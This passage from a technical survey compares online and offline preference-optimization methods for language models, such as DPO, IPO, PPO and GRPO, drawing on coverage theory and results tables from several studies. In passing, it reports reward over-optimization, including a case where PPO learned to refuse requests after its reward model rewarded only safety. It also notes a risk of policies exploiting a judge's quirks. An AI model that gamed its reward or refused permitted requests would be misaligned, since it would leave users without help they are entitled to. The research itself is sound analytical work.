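The offline learner trained on the relabelled pairs with the IPO loss. The online learner used the same loss on pairs of responses sampled from its current policy. A preference model fitted to the relabelled pairs picked the preferred response in each sampled pair. The preference model and both policies each had 770 million parameters.

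The golden model then compared each policy's responses with those of a baseline policy, which had trained online against the golden model itself. As a policy's KL divergence from its starting point grew, its win rate rose and then fell. The online learner generally had the higher win rate at the same KL, and it reached a higher peak on all four datasets, though the gap was smaller on Chat Arena and harmlessness. Tuning doesn't explain the online learner's advantage, because the researchers tried many settings for the offline learner and only one for the online learner.

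Tang and colleagues tested whether online learning does better because the learner sees a wider range of responses. They saved every pair from an online run, which had 4,000 batches of 32 pairs. An offline learner that receives these batches in the same order repeats the online run, apart from small numerical differences between computations. They then shuffled the pairs and trained an offline learner on them, again with several settings. This learner had the same prompts, responses and labels as the online one, but overall it did little better than the offline learner trained on the original pairs.

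Order can matter if the policy cannot fit every pair. In the earlier example of a restricted policy, the true rewards were 24, 12 and 0, and the number x controlled how strongly the policy favored y₁. Online DPO reached x = 4, the best policy in the class, and offline DPO stopped at 1.51. If we save pairs from an online run, half from the starting policy and half from the final one, and fit DPO to the mixture, x settles at about 2.1, by a calculation that is not in any paper. The regularized value is 17.0, compared with 15.6 for offline DPO and 20.3 for online DPO. The mixture still contains many comparisons of y₂ with y₃, which keep x low. Those comparisons are rare late in online training because the policy almost never generates y₂ by then.

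If this is why order matters, order should matter less for larger models, which can fit more pairs at once. Tang and colleagues repeated the experiment on three of the tasks with policies of up to 11 billion parameters. The gap between the shuffled learner and the online learner shrank considerably on two tasks, but the trend was unclear on the third, Chat Arena. The gap between ordinary offline training and online training also shrank, but more slowly. These results fit the explanation, although the larger models also trained for fewer steps with smaller batches.

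There were two exceptions. On Chat Arena, the shuffled learner came close to the online one even at the smallest size. With the "best-of-2" loss, which ignores the losing response and trains the policy to imitate the winner, the shuffled learner matched the online learner over the range of KL that training covered. On Chat Arena, even ordinary offline training with this loss did about as well as online training. So coverage explains more of the gap for some losses and datasets than for others.

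### Why this doesn't refute the coverage theorems

The shuffling test is evidence that coverage is not the only cause of the gap, but it does not contradict Song and colleagues' theorems. Their negative result is that DPO and IPO can fail badly if coverage is poor, which does not rule out other causes of failure when coverage is good. Their positive result assumes that the learner has a small error on its training data. A policy that has taken only a few thousand gradient steps, or that can't fit all the pairs, may not meet that assumption.

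The choice of IPO also complicates the test. With full coverage, the best policy under the IPO loss is proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{p(y\succ\mu|x)/\beta},$$

where p(y ≻ μ|x) is the chance that y beats a response from the distribution μ that produced the data. Changing the source of the responses therefore changes the target, even though the loss stays the same. In the invented case with responses A, B and C, offline IPO on pairs from the reference would give C a probability of 63% at β = 0.1. Online IPO, which always compares the policy's responses with each other, would settle at about 70%. DPO's target does not shift in this way if Bradley–Terry holds and the policy class is unrestricted.

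Another experiment by Tang and colleagues shows how much coverage can matter. They used a policy from the end of online training to generate new pairs of responses, which the golden model then labeled. These responses were much better than those in the original dataset, but an offline learner trained on them barely improved on its starting policy. They suggest that the theory failed because it assumes the data cover all responses.

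Good data can be useless to a learner whose policy rarely writes the responses in it. Suppose the starting policy writes each of two excellent responses one time in a million. Training on a comparison between them could make the winner ten times as likely and the loser a tenth as likely. The policy would still write something else more than 99.99% of the time, and the comparison contains no information about the quality of those other responses. Unlike the pessimistic methods described earlier, IPO doesn't steer the learner away from responses outside the data.

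Including responses from the starting policy helped offline training. Tang and colleagues built one dataset that paired the starting policy's responses with those of an online policy after 800 steps, and another that paired the online policy's responses from steps 800 and 4,000. Both datasets contrast a weaker policy with a stronger one, but offline training worked better on the first. It worked about as well on the original pairs as on the first dataset. The original pairs resemble the starting policy's responses because the researchers had fine-tuned that policy on them.

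### How far the best responses lie from the reference

If the reference policy often generates the best responses, moving the samples closer to the current policy should make little difference. Tajwar and colleagues tested this by varying where the reward peaks. In their toy task, each response has 10 tokens from a vocabulary of 100, and the learner has access to the true reward. They kept the total number of samples fixed and changed how often the learner drew new ones. Frequent sampling helped much more when the highest rewards went to responses that the reference policy rarely generated.

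They then trained language models with PPO on rewards based on length, using a reward model fitted to preference pairs. When the true reward favored the shortest responses, more recent samples led to shorter responses and faster progress. When it favored responses close to the average length of 203, the age of the samples made almost no difference. A third version again favored short responses, but 95% of the responses in the preference data were truncated, which made them unlike the reference model's responses. The advantage of more recent samples, measured by the fitted reward, was even larger in this version.

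The theory of coverage would predict this pattern. If the optimal policy is close to the reference, samples from either policy cover nearly the same responses. In Kim and colleagues' bounds, the advantage of online data also disappears when the coverage constant is close to 1, although their learner gets new labels and the learner here does not.

Tajwar and colleagues also trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of general instructions. A gold reward model supplied the preference labels and judged the final policies. Training on more recent samples again gave a higher gold reward, both for REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, and for a method that imitates the policy's samples, weighting each by its exponentiated reward. Preference labels often favor longer responses than people write, so on real data the reward may well peak away from the reference.

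### Replacing human comparisons with the policy's own summaries

Swamy and colleagues used DPO throughout, which avoided IPO's shifting target. In their summarization experiments, the reward model and the offline DPO policy started from the same checkpoint and were trained on the same set of about 93,000 human comparisons. For online DPO, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the starting policy, about 2.3 million in all, and used the reward model to choose one pair for each prompt.

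Online and offline DPO took the same number of gradient steps from the same starting model, so longer training doesn't explain online DPO's lead. An extra online round after offline DPO also helped much more than a second pass through the human comparisons.

GPT-4o judged the summaries, so online training might have exploited a quirk of that judge. Swamy and colleagues checked this with an objective that combines the likelihood of the human comparisons with a penalty for reverse KL from the reference, estimated from the policy's own samples. The extra online round improved this objective too, so the gain is less likely to be an artifact of the judge. But the improvement could come from either part of the objective, and offline DPO does not measure the KL on samples from the policy it trains.

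Extra prompts made little difference, and online DPO's lead shrank to 2 points on the narrower dataset. With 600 evaluation prompts, a single win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so this lead may be noise. The 8.4-point gain from an online round after offline DPO on that dataset is much less likely to be noise.

The experiment may not have held all other factors fixed. The policy generated its summaries at a sampling temperature of 0.1, which concentrates probability on the most likely words. To match this, the researchers multiplied the policy's token scores by ten when they computed the online DPO loss. Their appendix mentions this step only for online DPO. If the offline runs lacked it, a given change in the token scores would have changed the log ratios more in the online runs, so the same β and learning rate would have had different effects in the two settings.

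### How recent do the samples need to be?

Swamy and colleagues' online runs collected samples only once, before training. When a run started from the supervised model, that model generated every response and a reward model labelled them. Lanchantin and colleagues call almost the same procedure "offline DPO". Their experiment tests what is gained by replacing the samples during training, which Swamy and colleagues did not do.

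They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems and, separately, on requests users sent to ChatGPT. For mathematics, a program compared each answer with a reference answer, and each DPO pair contained one correct and one incorrect response. For the requests, Athene-RM-8B scored the responses, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones formed a pair. In the table, s is the number of updates between refreshes of the model that writes the responses. The table also includes GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method.

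| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 33.9% | 27.3% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO (s = ∞) | 53.7% | 36.4% | 53.2% | 38.2 |
| DPO, s = 100 | 58.9% | 39.3% | – | – |
| DPO, s = 10 | 57.2% | 39.4% | 81.6% | 43.0 |
| DPO, s = 5 | – | – | 78.7% | 49.8 |
| Online DPO (s = 1) | 58.7% | 39.6% | 83.1% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 75.2% | 54.3 |

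The first two columns show accuracy on mathematics problems. The AlpacaEval scores are length-controlled win rates. An older GPT-4 judged AlpacaEval, and GPT-4o judged Arena-Hard.

Refreshing the samples clearly helped on both tasks. On mathematics, refreshing them every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing them after every update. On user requests, refreshing them every 10 updates (s = 10) captured about 95% of the gain from offline to online DPO on AlpacaEval, but only about 40% on Arena-Hard. Refreshing them every 100 updates made training on user requests unstable. There were only 1,000 of these prompts, and 32 updates covered them all.

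The mathematics comparison changes more than the samples. The online and semi-online DPO runs updated the reference policy along with the model that wrote the responses, while offline DPO kept a fixed reference. Updating the reference weakens the KL penalty over time, so it may account for part of the gain. Keeping the reference fixed in online DPO, however, could make the responses extremely short and less accurate. All the DPO runs on user requests kept the reference fixed and used the same β, so that comparison better isolates the effect of the samples.

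This comparison still doesn't test whether sampling helps without new preference information. In both tasks, the original source of labels judged the online learner's latest responses. On mathematics, for example, the learner could learn that a new kind of mistake was wrong. The offline learner received judgements only on the starting model's responses. The results therefore support the previous section's theory of fresh labels more directly than they support explanations based on a fixed set of labels.

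Training that improved scores on the training task also made the policy worse in other ways. Online DPO on the user requests alone reduced accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. On mathematics, the policy's word choices became much less varied during online and semi-online training, which a benchmark that only counts wins or correct answers does not measure.

The earlier studies also suggest that samples don't have to be perfectly fresh, at least for losses such as DPO and IPO. Tang and colleagues found that shuffling the online data slightly did no harm, but shuffling it more thoroughly lowered performance. PPO was more sensitive in Tajwar and colleagues' runs, which drew new samples after every one to four updates. Even within this range, older samples slowed progress on the task that favored short responses.

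The difference between one and four updates in those PPO runs seems to conflict with Lanchantin and colleagues' success at s = 100. But the DPO loss can use pairs from any source, while PPO's update is designed for samples from a policy close to the current one. Tajwar and colleagues also look at progress during training, while Lanchantin and colleagues compare the best checkpoint from each run. Reusing samples for several updates was less harmful. PPO did about as well with eight passes over each batch as with one, probably because its loss ignores responses whose probability has already changed a lot.

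### New responses or a better judge?

Online training with a fitted reward model changes both the responses and how the learner uses the labels. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these changes. They trained Pythia-2.8B on about 4,700 single-turn prompts from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. A golden reward model based on Mistral-7B provided the true preferences. They also fitted an explicit reward model to the golden labels, starting from the same checkpoint as the policies.

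Iterative DPO ran for three rounds, each using a third of the prompts. In each round, the policy generated eight responses per prompt, and either the explicit reward model or the implicit reward of a DPO policy was used to select the best and worst.

They also tested the opposite change, keeping the original responses and replacing the labels. Their method, DP3O (distilled preference probability policy optimization), trains the policy with DPO on a weighted average of the original label and the explicit model's predicted win rate. For example, if that model predicts a 70% win rate for the preferred response and the two are weighted equally, the target is 85% instead of 100%.

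| Training | New responses? | Source of labels | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | No | Golden labels | 63.3% |
| DP3O | No | Golden labels and explicit model | 68.0% |
| Iterative DPO | Yes | Implicit reward | 66.8% |
| Iterative DPO | Yes | Explicit model | 72.7% |
| Iterative DP3O | Yes | Explicit model's probabilities | 74.3% |

The win rate averages comparisons with the starting policy and with the dataset's preferred responses, as judged by the golden model. Adding new responses judged by the implicit reward raised offline DPO's win rate by 3.5 points, and using the explicit model as the judge instead added another 5.9. DP3O gained 4.7 points without new responses, about half of iterative DPO's full lead over offline DPO. In a larger test with Mistral-7B, DP3O performed about as well as iterative DPO in roughly half the computing time.

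The explicit model therefore seems to explain a large part of the gap in this setting. The experiment doesn't fully separate labeling from sampling, though, because the judge chooses which two of the eight responses enter the training data as well as which one wins. The explicit model also trained with a learning rate ten times that of the policies, so its advantage over the implicit reward may not come entirely from its form.

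Zhang and colleagues suggest that an explicit model needs fewer labels because it can represent fewer preference patterns. To test this, they trained both kinds of model on random labels. The implicit model memorized the labels almost perfectly in three passes, while the explicit model did no better than guessing. This fits Swamy and colleagues' idea that training favors simple rewards. But the test shows only what each model learned in three passes. A network with more than a billion parameters could probably memorize a few thousand labels with any output layer if trained long enough.

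These results seem hard to reconcile with the shuffling test. The shuffled learner had labels from an explicit preference model and thousands of responses from improving policies, but usually gained little. DP3O keeps the responses close to the starting policy, whereas the shuffled data include both early and late responses from the start of training. DP3O also provides the policy with probabilities, which indicate how close each comparison was. The losses, datasets and model sizes differ too, so the two studies don't establish whether labels or timing matter more in general.

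The evidence also doesn't suggest that online training works by making the policy itself a better judge. Tang and colleagues used each policy's implicit reward to rank the original pairs. Offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of them correctly and online policies about half or fewer, but the online policies wrote better responses. Among the offline runs, ranking accuracy had little relation to win rate.

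A better judge of new responses helps only while it stays accurate. Zhang and colleagues tested this by randomly reversing some of the training labels.

| Labels reversed | Offline DPO | DP3O | Iterative DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 68.0% | 72.7% |
| 30% | 49.1% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| 45% | 37.6% | 39.9% | 11.3% |

When 45% of the labels are reversed, each one has at most about 1% of the information of a clean label, so 4,700 of them contain no more information than about 47 clean ones. The explicit model learns very little from them, and iterative DPO trains the policy on that model's mistakes for three rounds. The win rate fell in every round, from 19.3% to 12.8% and then 11.3%. Offline DPO trained on the same unreliable labels but did not use them to choose new training data.

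## Comparisons of complete training methods

The experiments in the previous section changed only the training samples. Switching between DPO and PPO also changes the loss, the amount of computation and often the labels. Most published comparisons change several of these at once, so they show which complete method did better but not which part of it made the difference.

In a 2023 summarization experiment by Rafailov and colleagues, DPO did slightly better than PPO. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) still cites their paper as evidence that PPO does worse than DPO. Shi and colleagues attribute PPO's lower performance to a weak reward model, while Xu and colleagues argue that PPO does badly on academic benchmarks because of its settings. Neither group repeated the summarization experiment, so both explanations are based on other tasks.

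### How much PPO's settings matter

Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons (HH-RLHF) and Code Llama 34B on programming problems. They modified a basic version of PPO by rescaling the advantages (which measure how much better a response scored than the critic expected), raising the batch size from 64 to 512, and letting the reference policy slowly follow the current one.

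| Training | Dialogue reward | Introductory programming problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.532 | 38.6% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% |
| With rescaled advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% |
| With larger batches as well | 0.716 | 42.3% |
| With a moving reference as well | 0.718 | 44.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 34.2% |

A reward model not used in training scored the dialogues. A programming problem counted as solved if any of five attempts passed all the tests.

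On programming, iterative DPO scored higher than basic PPO but lower than tuned PPO, so bad settings could explain a poor result for PPO. On the dialogue task, even basic PPO scored higher than iterative DPO, and offline DPO reached only 0.611, so PPO's settings hardly affect the comparison there.

The two methods were closer in the direct comparison on dialogue than in their rewards. GPT-4 compared their responses to 100 prompts, preferring PPO's on 42 and DPO's on 30, with 28 ties. PPO's win rate was 56%, counting each tie as half a win. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five. Human raters preferred PPO by 45 to 29.

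The largest gap was on CodeContest, a set of harder programming problems. PPO solved 22.4% of them, compared with 15.2% for the fine-tuned model, 3.2% for iterative DPO and none for offline DPO. Offline DPO had trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, and after one pass it wrote many meaningless snippets.

### When the comparisons come from other models

Xu and colleagues also tested how the source of the training data affects DPO's performance. They started from a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on general instructions and trained it on SafeRLHF, a dataset that compares responses on safety and helpfulness. In some runs they first fine-tuned the model on the dataset's safe responses, which made its outputs more like the responses being compared.

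| Training | Helpfulness | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −4.19 | 55.4% |
| DPO after extra fine-tuning | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | −2.96 | 99.9% |
| PPO | 1.69 | 99.5% |
| PPO after extra fine-tuning | 4.47 | 99.6% |

The extra fine-tuning made DPO much safer, while PPO was already almost always safe. The results for code generation were similar. Prior fine-tuning on code solutions raised the share of problems DPO solved from 0.24% to 12.8%, and PPO's share from 13.8% to 15.1%. Most of PPO's lead therefore disappeared once DPO's reference policy resembled the training data.

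Iterative DPO trained on the policy's own responses, which a learned reward model labelled. It closed the safety gap without new human labels, but its responses remained less helpful than PPO's.

The paper reports that PPO consistently outperformed DPO, but an appendix contains an exception. After removal of every pair whose two responses had the same safety label, DPO scored −2.86 on helpfulness and gave safe responses 95.8% of the time, while PPO scored −8.04 and 94.9%. The remaining labels favored responses only for safety, so the reward model learned to reward only safety and PPO learned to refuse requests. The runs may have started from different models, since the unfiltered scores listed beside them match different starting points in the table above. Even so, the result shows how PPO can do worse than DPO by optimizing a flawed reward too thoroughly.

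### Data, reward model and algorithm

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, changed one part of training at a time. They started from Tülu 2, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, and averaged scores over 11 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The table shows their results on UltraFeedback, a dataset of comparisons labelled by AI.

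| Change | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|
| Train the starting model with DPO | 56.8 | 61.0 |
| Replace UltraFeedback's overall ratings with averages over several aspects (DPO) | 60.3 | 61.0 |
| Replace DPO with PPO, using a 13B reward model | 61.0 | 62.2 |
| Replace the 13B reward model with a 70B one | 62.2 | 62.8 |
| Mix in mathematics and coding prompts | 62.8 | 62.4 |

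The choice of data mattered most. DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets. PPO beat DPO on all five datasets where the researchers ran both, by 0.1 to 1.2 points, averaging 0.7. Changing how UltraFeedback's ratings were combined also improved DPO by 0.7 points.

Differences in individual categories were larger than the average and went in both directions. PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO on coding and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. Its 2.3-point lead on safety came from a single dataset, Chatbot Arena, which made both policies less safe than the starting model. On the other four datasets, DPO was slightly safer on average. PPO's policies wrote out their reasoning more often, which may explain their better results on reasoning problems.

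The larger reward model was clearly better at choosing the best of 16 responses. Its choices improved on the starting model by 10.3 points, compared with 5.8 for the smaller one. Yet replacing the smaller reward model with the larger one improved PPO by only 0.6 points, mostly on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. A weak reward model may still explain the 2023 result, but these experiments suggest that a better one does not automatically produce a much better policy.

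The researchers repeated part of the study on Llama 3 8B. The paper states at one point that DPO did better on this model, but the reported averages are 64.1 for DPO, 64.9 for PPO with an 8B reward model and 65.8 for PPO with a 70B reward model. Adding mathematics and coding prompts lowered PPO's average to 58.9, below the starting model's 61.3.

### Newer methods and wider comparisons

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 runs, with the same compute budget for tuning each algorithm. The policies and the learned reward model had 2 billion parameters. DPO and IPO were among the best, along with GRPO, REINFORCE and imitation of the best of several samples, but PPO was not. The DPO tested here collected new preferences during training, so its high rank is not evidence for offline training. The judge was right only about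 70% of the time. If its errors were random, a true 10-point difference in win rate would appear as 4 points. With 200 prompts, each win rate also has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so small differences in rank mean little.

He and colleagues also included offline methods. They trained Qwen2-7B and used Qwen2-72B-Instruct to score or compare the online methods' new responses. The table gives each method's win rate against the starting policy, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo.

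| Method | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 67.2% | 81.3% | 77.9% | 75.5% |
| Offline SimPO | 64.6% | 86.5% | 68.3% | 73.1% |
| Online DPO | 78.5% | 88.9% | 83.6% | 83.6% |
| PPO | 72.9% | 80.6% | 82.9% | 78.8% |
| GRPO | 83.0% | 86.9% | 85.5% | 85.2% |
| DAR | 98.3% | 93.2% | 85.8% | 92.4% |

On Helpfulness, offline DPO tied with PPO, while offline SimPO beat PPO by 6 points and tied with GRPO. These results contradict the paper's claim that all online methods beat the offline ones. However, SimPO had an advantage on this task because the researchers chose its settings based on its Helpfulness results.

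PPO beat offline DPO on summaries, the opposite of the 2023 result. A stronger source of rewards could explain the change, but the policies, labels and judge also differed.

The last method, dual-regularized advantage regression (DAR), is He and colleagues' own. It replaces the policy-gradient update with weighted supervised fine-tuning on the policy's own samples. The weight on a response y is

$$w(y)=\min\left\{\left(\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi_t(y)}\right)^{\alpha}e^{A(y)/\beta},\ 20\right\},$$

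where π₀ is the initial policy and π_t the current one. The advantage A(y) is the response's score minus the average for four responses to the same prompt, rescaled over the batch. In these runs β was 0.05. Ignoring the first factor, a response reaches the maximum weight of 20 when its advantage is only 0.15 standard deviations, and at −0.15 its weight is 0.05. DAR therefore mostly imitates above-average responses and ignores the rest.

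DAR led GRPO by 15 points on summaries but by a negligible margin on harmlessness. Its lead was also smaller in a test with a 70B reward model trained on human preferences, where DAR won 54.2% of comparisons with the starting model, GRPO won 50.5%, and RLOO, a variant of REINFORCE, won 52.3%.

The feedback also gave PPO, GRPO and DAR an advantage over online DPO. They used numerical scores from the 72B model, while online DPO used the model's pairwise choices. On harmlessness, the scores agreed with human labels 74% of the time and the choices 67%.

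### When a program can check the answer

Programming and mathematics experiments often use the true reward, because a program can check any new response. The policy then has no reward model to exploit, and each checked response provides new information, so the data-processing argument does not apply.

The KL penalty can also become irrelevant. Xu and colleagues set the reward to 10 for a correct program and 0 for an incorrect one, with β = 0.1. The optimal policy therefore multiplies the odds of a correct program by e^100 relative to the reference policy, which amounts to writing correct programs however large the KL divergence. Their experiment tests how well each method turns a known reward into a policy, not how well it learns what people prefer.

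Such labels are unanimous, which poses a problem for DPO, but its loss is still usable. When Lanchantin and colleagues used a program to check newly generated answers, online DPO and GRPO performed almost equally well on mathematics.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared offline DPO with a version of GRPO on GSM8K, using Qwen 2.5 models. At 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO solved 58.0% of the problems and DPO 49.1%. At 0.5 billion, DPO was slightly ahead, 34.0% to 32.5%, and GRPO used 46 times as much computation as the offline methods. On MATH, a harder set of problems, the two 1.5-billion-parameter models scored 26.6% and 26.5%. Li suggests that GRPO's lead on GSM8K came more from producing answers in the expected format than from reasoning.

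GRPO's 9-point lead over DPO depended on the version of GRPO. A model trained with a variant that adjusts whole responses instead of single tokens solved only 39.6% of the problems, so the gap between the two online methods was twice the better one's lead over DPO.

Li also ran 20 versions of the DPO loss with five random seeds each. None was significantly better than the original after correction for multiple tests. They may still differ in quality, because the best was ahead by 4.1 points and the test was too weak to detect small differences. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO reached 85.8% and DPO 83.9%, but Li did no online runs at that size.

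Preferences about tone or helpfulness have no such checker. The open training recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses RLHF for these qualities. It takes only the prompts from HH-RLHF and gets its scores from an outside 8B reward model. On a more varied set of prompts, the reward model's scores were less reliable, and the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse.

### What else changed

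The table lists the main differences between the methods in each study.

| Study | Policy and task | Source of labels | Reward model | Compute and tuning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | Up to 6B, summaries | People | At most 6B | Only PPO generated text during training | Against human-written summaries, DPO won 61% and PPO 57% |
| Xu and colleagues, dialogue | Llama 2 7B, HH-RLHF | People | Size not stated | DPO: 2 passes, batch size tuned. PPO: 5 passes, several settings tuned | PPO preferred 42 to 30 |
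| Xu and colleagues, code | Code Llama 34B, CodeContest | Test programs | None | DPO: 1 pass. PPO: up to 16 | PPO 22.4%, DPO 0% |
| Ivison and colleagues | Tülu 2 13B, 11 benchmarks | People, web votes and AI, by dataset | 13B | Same labelled pairs, PPO also generated text | PPO ahead by 0.7 points |
| Spangher and colleagues | Gemma 2B, summaries and dialogue | Reward model fitted to human labels | 2B | Equal budgets, 27 settings each | Online DPO in the top group, PPO not |
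| He and colleagues | Qwen2-7B, summaries and dialogue | 72B model for online methods, unspecified for offline ones | None besides the 72B model | PPO: 5 values of β, 1–2 passes. Online DPO: borrowed settings, 5 passes | PPO 3.3 and online DPO 8.2 points above offline DPO |
| Li | Qwen 2.5 1.5B, GSM8K | Correct answers | None | No tuning per method, GRPO took about 6 times as long as supervised fine-tuning | GRPO ahead by 8.9 points |

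None of these results contradicts the equivalence theorem of Swamy and colleagues. Ivison and colleagues used the same labels for both methods, but the theorem also requires exact optimization and matching model classes. The 0.7-point difference they found could come from not meeting either of these requirements.

Song and colleagues' coverage theorem is about regularized value, but no result in the table subtracts a KL penalty. Xu and colleagues limited reward scores to 20, much as the theorem assumes. At β = 0.1, however, this only limits the KL to 400. Over 256 tokens, the maximum length in their dialogue task, that would let the policy make each token almost five times as likely as the reference does. When Xu and colleagues removed the penalty, PPO still reached a dialogue reward of 0.705, compared with 0.611 for DPO. The penalty therefore cannot be the main source of PPO's lead in that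 experiment.

Testing Shi and colleagues' results on restricted models requires knowing which model class was inadequate. Replacing a 13B reward model with a 70B one doesn't show this, because the larger model may also learn more from the same labels. The results of He and colleagues fit the theory of fresh labels, but the online methods received labels that the offline methods did not.

### How large is the advantage?

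The study by Ivison and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of the algorithm when the reward has to be learned. PPO's average lead of 0.7 points is small partly because the benchmarks include factual knowledge, which preference training barely changed. Training on UltraFeedback improved the starting model by 5.4 points with PPO and 4.2 with DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, which measures wins in open-ended conversation, PPO led by 3.4 points on average. Together with the 56% win rate in Xu and colleagues' dialogue test, these results suggest that PPO has an advantage of about one point on broad benchmarks and a few points in win rate.

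Online methods had much larger leads in some experiments that supplied new labels or used a program to check the model's answers. Those advantages matter to a developer with the same resources, but the experiments do not show how much PPO gains from a fixed set of human comparisons.

Safety is an exception, because PPO led by large margins with reward models fitted to fixed comparisons. On SafeRLHF, its share of safe responses was 44 points higher than DPO's, or 28 points higher after the extra fine-tuning. In Ivison and colleagues' study, PPO led by 12 points on safety after training on Chatbot Arena. Both leads depended heavily on the data. The SafeRLHF gap disappeared when the researchers removed pairs with matching safety labels, and PPO did not lead on average in safety across Ivison and colleagues' other four datasets.

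When Ivison and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF data, PPO's average score was only 0.1 points higher than DPO's, although Xu and colleagues had found that PPO clearly led in dialogue reward on the same dataset. PPO did not outperform offline DPO on the Helpfulness task in He and colleagues' study. Ivison and colleagues also found that DPO scored higher than PPO on truthfulness with four of their five datasets.
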